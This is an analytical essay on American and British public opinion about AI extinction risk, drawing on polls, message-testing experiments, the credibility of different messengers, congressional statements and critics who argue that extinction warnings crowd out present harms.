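In April, YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults who had just answered a question about pausing AI development. That question might have made them more anxious, but a second YouGov poll later that month gave the same total. The bigger problem is that the series has no reading from before the letter, so it can show how long concern lasted but not how much the letter raised it. Concern faded slowly, as Downs would expect. YouGov found it nearly as high in November, and the low of 36 percent, which MarketingProfs reports in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, came a year after that.

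YouGov (2025) found that concern then recovered without a famous open letter to prompt it. The recovery may be smaller than it looks. A sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so a six-point difference between two such samples is only just large enough to take seriously.

General unease about AI has been steadier. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The warnings may have caused this lasting rise, but people were also trying chatbots for the first time. Gallup's results (2026) varied more, with 40 percent of Americans saying AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026.

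The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Coxon's post and Trump's talk of a hoax may have widened this gap, but they probably didn't create it. Early in 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were already concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. The gap is recent, though. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties were level in June 2025 on the milder question of AI in daily life.

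Several polls came out within days of Coxon's resignation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on the same day and may describe the same poll, with the Tribune giving the figure as about two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. The headline overstates that result, because people can accept that something might happen without being terrified of it.

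*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 73 percent of Americans at the end of September were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were "very" concerned. That is twice the share who told YouGov they were very concerned in April 2023. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since it is easier to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. But Quinnipiac also asked in March, before the warnings and the attacks on Hugging Face, and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's own daily lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, little changed from March. People seem to have connected the news with the fate of humanity without changing their view of AI in everyday life.

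British opinion moved in the same direction, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings. It is too early to know whether the rise will last. Most of the fall in concern after the pause letter came more than seven months later, so even a high reading this winter would be weak evidence that the rise will last.

### Support for regulation

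Warnings could do less to change what people want from government, because most Americans already wanted regulation. In a November 2022 poll by Harris and the research organisation MITRE, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, 82 percent said they would support it. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) cites that figure and reports a poll of 2,444 adults that the research group Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter made headlines. In that poll, 70 percent said a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

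Monmouth had asked nearly the same question in January, and only 55 percent had been in favour. The 15-point difference could easily come from the polls' methods rather than from the letter. Both polls also included similar questions about whether AI would do more good than harm, and the share expecting more good was 9 percent in Monmouth's poll and 48 percent in Elsey and Moss's. Opinion can't have swung that far towards optimism in three months of alarming news, so that 39-point gap must mostly come from differences in method. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves" and offered fewer answers to choose from.

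Wording also affected support for the pause. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour, depending on the version of the question, one of which mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. When Elsey and Moss mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed, support was 51 percent, with 25 percent against. A small majority therefore supported a pause in April 2023, but part of that support depended on hearing who had signed.

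The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans would like to slow AI down but not stop it, which falls well short of the ban that Sanders proposed. In May, 71 percent had already said that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

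Support for regulation is more bipartisan than worry about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a bipartisan belief that government has done too little. But most voters aren't confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* compares Fox News polls in which 39 percent were confident in 2023 and 36 percent in January 2026, despite three years of warnings, summits and an executive order.

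### Importance beside other issues

Public concern about AI is weakest on measures of salience. In the month when 46 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction, 72 percent told Elsey and Moss that they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, which ranked behind asteroids. Elsey and Moss suspected that the word "concerned" in YouGov's question covered too many attitudes. A person can use it to mean that extinction would be very bad, which is hard to dispute, without thinking it likely or worrying about it.

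Little had changed by the early summer of 2026, according to a poll of 3,008 registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and that 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of those polled thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

If 27 percent of voters think extinction is likely and 25 percent think so without ranking AI highly, only about 2 percent both think extinction is likely and rank AI highly. Since 6 percent rank AI highly, roughly 4 percent do so without thinking extinction is likely. Allowing for rounding, most of the voters who cared most about AI in June 2026 were apparently thinking about something else, perhaps jobs or data centres.

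"Don't care" may be an unfair description of the quarter of voters in Jain's title. Some may think extinction is far off or that no politician could prevent it, and a voter who can't pay the rent already has two more urgent issues. Jain's poll also predates the July incidents and Coxon's post by weeks or months, and the big September findings are about belief and worry, not how voters rank AI risk against other issues. Salience may have risen that autumn, but the finding that 73 percent were concerned isn't evidence that it did.

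### What a warning does to its audience

Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of a message if some participants don't receive it. Only one of the experiments in the table below had such a control group.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, recruited Americans and Dutch people online and asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, before and after they read an article or watched a video about the danger. In April 2023 it repeated the exercise with seven newer items. A master's student at Oxford compared a fearful article, a hopeful one and a mixture of the two. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

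| Experiment | Participants | Control group | Main result | Measured again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, first round | 500, in ten surveys of 50 | No | Average estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | No |
| Observatory, April 2023 | 350, in seven surveys of 50 | No | Average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item | No |
| Fearful and hopeful articles | 1,200, in four random groups | Yes | All three articles raised perceived risk, the fearful one most | No |
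| Harvard talk | 89 who answered before and after | No | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | No |

In the Observatory's second round, the average estimate rose after every item. The largest rise followed Yudkowsky's article in Time, which demanded a complete shutdown of advanced AI. The average rose by about 8 points even after the White House briefing at which a question about everyone dying drew laughter. The median barely moved after that item, so a few viewers must have changed their estimates a great deal.

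Some of the effect probably comes from respondents trying to please the researchers, since anyone who gives a number, watches a frightening video and gets the same question again a few minutes later can guess how the researchers expect the answer to change. The Observatory didn't test how long the change lasted, and relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. If so, the average gain of 6.8 points would shrink to between 3 and 4.

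The Observatory's comparison of its two rounds is more useful for seeing how readily people think of AI as an extinction risk. Before seeing any material, participants named three events that might cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Only about 12 percent mentioned AI in April 2023, up from about 7 percent in December 2022. The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out around or between those dates, and at least 80 percent of the second group had heard of ChatGPT, but the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible for the rise.

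The Oxford experiment provides the best evidence on what kind of warning works. On a scale of risk from 1 to 7, 9 percent of those who read the fearful article chose the highest level, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful article had a slightly larger effect than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people a little more willing to read about the risks and discuss them.

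This suggests that a frightening message works better when it includes a plausible remedy. The pause letter had one, but the Statement on AI Risk and Coxon's post didn't. The evidence is modest because there was only one article of each kind, and the articles may have differed in more than tone. The student also admitted to testing too many things at once. In larger randomised experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that the warnings raise concern about catastrophe.

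The Harvard event is the weakest test, but it allows a comparison between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments. Soares, a co-author of the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes. Among the 15 people who said they had heard "a little" about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The average estimate rose by 12 points in that group, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge, and by 3 among those with a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

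Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are too few to show that experts find the case less convincing the more they hear of it. They also sorted the audience by prior knowledge but asked about it only after the event, when someone shaken by the talk might well have decided that he had known very little. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate of around 50 percent before Soares spoke, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey.

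### The argument for jobs and children

If warnings can persuade people but leave AI near the bottom of their priorities, campaigners might do better with another message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They take the danger of extinction seriously and want laws that reduce it. But they think that legislators will side with the industry unless a large part of the public demands action, and that talk of extinction won't produce that demand.

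Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They want to find a message that works, so they have good reason to test several, but less reason to be cautious about the one that performs best.

Part of the evidence on public interest comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Statement on AI Risk came out, and the Bletchley summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped much higher after news about people who had died after long conversations with chatbots, above all Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose story broke in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

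The comparison is striking, but partly because of how Google scales its charts. Google doesn't publish the number of searches. It sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and draws everything else in proportion, so one very large spike makes every other line look flat. Most people who heard about the pause letter wouldn't type "AI extinction" but might search for Hinton, or ask whether AI is going to kill us. The peak in May 2023 is also evidence that a warning briefly raised interest.

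Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. This method is called maximum difference scaling. A simple way to score it is:

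score = (times picked as most likely − times picked as least likely) / times shown

With these numbers, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one as the most likely 700 times and as the least likely 1,050 times (invented figures), it would score −0.1. A score of zero means people picked a message as the most likely as often as they picked it as the least likely.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children came second and had the most consistent scores from one message to another. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill a great many people, scored higher than existential risk, perhaps because a bomb is easy to picture.

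The test shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them works. Because it ranks six themes against one another, a theme could come first without moving anyone to act, or last despite being effective. A control group could have settled whether the messages work. The researchers also recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. Their focus groups give reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be the better theme for a campaign, despite the lower score.

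### Why extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological causes:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, they defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unrealistic.
- People remember and respond to information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

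They acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI. The evidence above doesn't support the ideas equally. If reminders of death made people dismiss the warning, their estimates of the risk should have stayed flat or fallen after they read a frightening article, but the estimates rose in all the experiments. People might start dismissing the warning days later, but nobody measured that. Underestimating exponential growth ought to make people think extinction unlikely, yet 27 percent of voters thought it likely.

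The lack of a personal connection fits best, because it would explain why people accept the danger but consider it less pressing than everyday expenses such as rent. This explanation is close to McCombs's finding that news influences people's priorities only when they think a subject is relevant to them. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved its audience. Many viewers remembered bombed cities, and all of them had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

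### Does the argument survive 2026?

The paper appeared in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Its claim that there was "no strong evidence for growing public concern" about existential risk no longer holds, at least for American liberals. The claim was already slightly out of date at publication, since YouGov had recorded a rise in June 2025. Congress also responded quickly to the warnings of September 2026, with no sign that voters had first made AI a top priority. Politicians can evidently react to a warning before the public demands it, so mass mobilisation is less necessary than the paper assumes.

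The narrower claim, that everyday concerns move people to act more readily than extinction does, has held up better. In November voters passed nearly all the ballot measures on data centres, which people can see near their homes and which may raise their electricity bills. Worry about work has also grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 30 percent of employed Americans were concerned in March 2026 that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. Pew Research Center found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. Companion chatbots, which worry parents, have also led to many more state laws than frontier models have.

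The riskiest step in the argument is the one from public anger about children and jobs to general AI safety laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope this anger will lead to safety testing, audits, liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against a catastrophe, but they warn that it could stop at age limits and parental controls. So far, there are more signs of laws about particular products, such as those chatbot laws, than of a spillover into general ones. However, concern about children has helped frontier safety in another way, because children's groups helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

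Nobody has measured whether the majority who were frightened in September 2026 acted on their fear. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend counting campaign groups' members and donations, which would be much better evidence of mobilisation than another poll about people's fears.

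## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Most of the experiments on extinction warnings tested what the message said but not the effect of who said it. That may be a serious omission. Few voters or legislators can work out for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control, so they have to decide whom to believe.

One shortcut is to judge an issue by who speaks on it, which is called relying on elite cues. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around this in 1992. He argued that when prominent people in both parties agree, people who follow the news tend to move in the same direction. When the parties disagree, those people follow their own side, so the best-informed Democrats and Republicans end up furthest apart.

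Listeners can also consider what the speaker gave up to issue the warning. A sacrifice makes a warning more believable if an insincere person wouldn't make it, and such a warning is called a costly signal. Suppose that half of the AI staff who might issue a warning are sincere and half want publicity (all these figures are invented). If they can warn without giving anything up, perhaps 50 percent of the sincere staff and 40 percent of the others do, so the chance that a warning is sincere is 50/90, or 56 percent. If they must give up a fortune, perhaps 20 percent of the sincere staff and only 2 percent of the others still do, and the chance rises to 20/22, or 91 percent. A sincere warning can still be wrong, since people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

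### Celebrities and a pope

Celebrities mainly offer reach. Prince Harry's signature on the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence could suggest to people that the worry is respectable, even though it is no evidence about AI. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may have done the same for conservatives who would ignore a Berkeley professor. Nobody seems to have measured whether these signatures had that effect.

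Campaigners have since tried minor celebrities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels or tech tips got advice on explaining that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Their followers trust them, but on other subjects. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* of its first experiment reports that participants generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed to do especially well. One reader attributed this to his reputation as a genius with no party politics, while another thought that the writer James Barrat, who also appeared, was a very good speaker. The clips differed in too many ways for the experiment to show which explanation was right.

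Pope Leo XIV isn't a technical expert either, but he has no product to sell and belongs to no American party. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He thought many of the right principles were already known but that the world lacked institutions, especially international ones, to apply them (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, 2026). His warning is mostly about human dignity and responsibility. It is harder to dismiss as science fiction than a warning about extinction, but a legislator could quote it in support of almost any AI bill.

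The nearest precedent, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, isn't encouraging. Nan Li and colleagues found that American liberals who knew of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change, while conservatives who knew of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics also rated the pope as less credible on the subject. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that some believers would doubt a pope's credibility before they would change their minds.

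### Scientists outside the companies

University researchers start with more trust. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), they and international bodies were among those Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety, although one respondent in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns with the help of such researchers, so it benefits from this finding.

Geoffrey Hinton has an extra advantage because he is criticising his own life's work. Leaving Google in 2023 was a fairly weak sign of sincerity, since many people have retired by 75 and the sacrifice was small. He probably gave up more by saying that the methods that made him famous might be a disaster. Disagreement among experts weakens his position. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is badly overblown, so someone who goes by credentials can find support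 for either view.

AI scientists as a group also have a poor image. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a national panel to compare public views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was having unintended consequences. That belief might help Hinton, who makes much the same point.

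Most research on whether scientists lose credibility when they go from warning to demanding a policy concerns fields other than AI. *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, cites evidence that they can campaign for widely accepted measures without losing much credibility, though some contested measures, such as building nuclear power plants, are exceptions. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a large experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling. Scientists who joined the protests were trusted no less than those who only endorsed them, but there was little sign that joining or endorsing persuaded people to support the policy.

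Taking sides in party politics looks more dangerous. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that reminding people of Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden lowered trust in the journal among Donald Trump's supporters and did little or nothing to raise it among Biden's. By analogy, Hinton probably risks little by asking for safety tests and much more by appearing with one party's candidates.

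### Company heads

Testimony is usually most convincing when it goes against the speaker's own interest. If the head of a tobacco company had announced in 1955 that cigarettes caused cancer, people would have believed it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that their own industry's product might kill everyone, but many people suspect them of advertising, because both still sell the product and a warning that it could overpower humanity also implies that it is extremely capable. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* presents such warnings as a way of distracting people from present harms.

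Running an AI company doesn't make a person's warnings more credible. According to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI. A company head could make a warning more believable by giving up sales. Anthropic came fairly close to this in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, though it also got a great deal of publicity.

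Elon Musk is the hardest case because he has twice followed public warnings about AI by founding and funding an AI company. This doesn't prove that he is insincere, since someone who thinks superintelligence will be built anyway may want to build it first. OpenAI's founders reasoned in roughly this way. But ordinary ambition could lead to the same behavior, so listeners can learn very little from his warnings about what he believes.

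### Staff who resign

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is much closer to a costly signal. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own their shares. Coxon left after four months. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably kept their shares.

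The signal isn't perfect. Coxon still had shares in his previous employer, OpenAI. Strict regulation would probably lower their value, but damage to a competitor might raise it. He also gained publicity, since his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. And four months isn't long. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what competition would make it do later. He was mainly reporting what people inside the companies believed, and his colleagues' public agreement is better evidence of that than the shares.

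An earlier case suggests that the size of the sacrifice matters less than the theory implies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let its former staff keep their shares. Congress did not respond with anything like the uproar of September 2026. Coxon's warning came after the July hacking incidents and before an election, and his message was more quotable.

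### Experiments on the messenger

A proper test would give everyone the same warning and vary only the name attached to it. No such test of Musk, Hinton or Coxon seems to exist, but three experiments are somewhat similar.

The largest experiment, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI was good for the environment, to read that it was bad, or to read nothing. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100.

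| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are differences from the group that read nothing. The content of the message mattered a great deal, but the messenger hardly mattered. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be due to chance. However, the journalist in the experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific backing. Neither messenger was famous, partisan or rich from AI, the features people argue about with Musk.

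Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, showed 102 Chinese students short negative posts about AI from invented accounts. The students thought AI was more useful and easier to use when the account looked like an expert's. The study is small and its posts weren't about extinction, but it gives some support to the view that a company head's warning works as an advertisement.

The third study has the most relevant design. In April 2026 an experimenter showed 635 Chinese adults a post about an AI risk and randomly attributed it to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science personalities or an AI. *Data for* (Zhang, 2026) provides the raw data and a description of the design, but the description gives no results.

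### The Engagious focus groups

The most direct evidence on company heads comes from dial tests, which are focus groups where people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. The research firm Engagious held them with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds.

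In late July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August Engagious removed the names and described the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had seemed like conjecture in July, but now it seemed real to both liberals and conservatives.

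It would be easy to conclude that incidents persuade and executives don't. That may well be true, but the groups can't establish it:

- Engagious didn't assign people at random to one script or the other. The conservatives who came in August may simply have been easier to persuade.
- Focus groups are small, and people in them hear one another. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the dial scores.
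- The script changed in other ways. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising.
- Two or three weeks of news about AI passed between the rounds.

Even with randomisation, Engagious would have compared testimony with an event, not one messenger with another. To learn whether the messenger matters, it would have to tell every participant the Hugging Face story and vary who told it.

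The July result is also odd if people simply follow their own party's elites. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump, so his name should have made the warning more persuasive to conservatives than to liberals. Perhaps Altman's and Amodei's names offset that effect. It seems more likely that liberals were more willing to believe the warning whoever gave it, since Democrats were already somewhat more worried than Republicans about technology ending the human race.

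The groups' support for regulation may matter more for policy. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Conservatives were willing to accept the rules even though the warnings from company heads had not persuaded them of the danger.

### What legislators say

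Legislators hear from far more messengers than voters do. To find out what they had absorbed, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong used AI models to review the public statements of every member of Congress and published the results in January 2026 as *What Washington Says About AGI*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o scored the members on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they saw AI as a race with China.

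Roughly 20 members took human-level AI seriously. For 151 of them, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found no substantial quotation about AI at all. The contributor listed 21 names with a short description of each, and sorting those descriptions by party gives this:

| | Worried about safety, at least to some extent | Mostly or only worried about losing to China |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, and Bernie Sanders | 10 | 1 |
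| Republicans | 4 | 6 |

Democrats and Republicans were therefore equally likely to take the technology seriously, but they tended to draw opposite conclusions. A legislator convinced by a warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful may want America to build it first.

The quotations are more trustworthy than the scores. The contributor checked every quotation in the article and many of the others, and mentions one minor mistake. The scores had only a spot check. Language models are inconsistent when they score people from 0 to 100, and nobody compared these scores with human readers' judgements, the usual safeguard. The list of names is a reasonable guide to who had spoken up by January. The graphs, including one in which the most worried members are mostly Democrats, deserve less weight. The search may also have missed some statements, and a commenter who works in policy pointed out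 that what politicians say can differ from how they vote. The analysis predates the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post, so the list would surely be longer today.

Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety have some technical training. Bill Foster worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying machine learning in his seventies. Members with this background can follow the argument themselves, so they have less need for the warning to come from someone famous.

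Dozens of members of Congress demanded action that week, but the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This is only one anonymous remark, but the view may be more common than public statements suggest, because members who were unimpressed had little reason to say so publicly at the time. A committee's senior Democrat also has a good deal of influence over which bills move. Even so, Coxon's warning didn't alienate this lawmaker entirely, since the same person agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee. An extreme warning can apparently help get the subject onto the agenda even when it fails to convince someone of the danger.

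The person giving the warning may not need to be famous either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that in Britain, a three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team used the extinction argument, and its members were almost unknown to voters. Unlike the signatories of an open letter, they had time to answer objections in person.

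### Do repeated warnings wear out?

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, noted that Hinton's July 2025 speech in Shanghai had the same title as almost all his speeches since leaving Google. Officials and scientists from China, America and Europe nodded gravely, as they had at earlier conferences. Dong thinks this agreement hid how little governments were doing together.

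That could be fatigue, but a repeated warning might also have less effect for other reasons. Some listeners are already convinced, which may be why the people who knew the arguments best changed their views least in the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares. Others may agree but not know what to do about it.

Real fatigue would mean that concern falls among people who keep hearing the warning. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic Foundation surveys in five countries, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The figure is second-hand, and a change in the question or the sample may partly explain so large a fall. In YouGov's American polls, concern fell much less after 2023 and then recovered, and Congress reacted more strongly to a warning in September 2026 than it had in 2023. Old warnings from the same people generally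 seem to lose their news value, while a new messenger or incident can revive the subject.

A false alarm would do more damage than repetition. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past tornado warnings had been false. Warnings about AI have mostly been hard to call false alarms because they seldom give a date. Coxon's does, and although he says only "could", opponents will quote him in 2030 if nothing has happened.

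### Is concern becoming partisan?

AI policy began with an unusual advantage, because the issue was so new that the parties had no settled positions for their members to copy. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of legislators with case studies from those early years and finds broad support in both parties, even for fairly controversial kinds of regulation.

Democratic and Republican voters still hold similar views on specific measures. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Tech.co, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans wanted Congress to address loss of control, and 72 percent of each wanted compulsory safety tests before release. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October Associated Press poll in which about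 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and few thought either party was better at handling AI. The Associated Press poll came out three weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, so his statement hadn't obviously turned his supporters against safety rules.

The parties differ more on whom to trust. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies. By May 2026 hardly any Democrats viewed them favourably, while Republicans had warmed to them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Even so, Democrats tend to believe the companies' warnings and Republicans tend to doubt them. Trust in scientists also differs by party, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey that otherwise found little polarisation over AI.

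Voters also split by party over international agreements. A May poll by Fox News (2026) found that 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. This split is a much bigger problem for supporters of a superintelligence treaty than for supporters of domestic testing.

Republican politicians are divided on AI regulation. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), published by a conservative institute, describes how Republican leaders twice failed to get preemption of state AI laws into must-pass bills. Josh Hawley wants federal testing, and Steve Bannon wants a ban on superintelligence. As long as figures like these keep speaking out, Republican voters who look to their party for cues will hear more than one position.

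If Zaller is right, any split should appear first among people who follow politics closely, so it might not show up in party averages for some time. The large gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction in September's YouGov poll may be an early sign, since people who identify as either tend to be more political than the average voter. The messengers most likely to widen that gap are Trump, who has made disbelief the Republican president's position, and Sanders, who has made a ban the cause of the Democratic left.

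## Did extinction warnings crowd out other harms or serve the companies?

Many critics of the extinction warnings want AI regulated at least as much as Hinton does. Some argue that the warnings direct attention to the wrong dangers. Others argue that the warnings serve the companies building AI or come from a small network of wealthy donors.

### What the critics say

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four replied that some of the letter's recommendations were good, such as labelling synthetic media, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They blamed the harms of AI on the people and corporations that deploy it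 (DAIR, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). They wanted regulation to address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

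Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives play up a future danger so that documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small beside it, and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He contrasts this with the response of several American cigarette company heads, who met in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. He doubts that the AI executives planned their approach together and thinks they simply noticed that the story worked.

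Some of his evidence is weak. He writes that US government documents from years such as 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that year's White House report did discuss superintelligent machines escaping human control, although it set the worry aside. He also says that von der Leyen quoted the Statement on AI Risk in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. But the Commission didn't propose delaying the Act's high-risk rules until November 2025.

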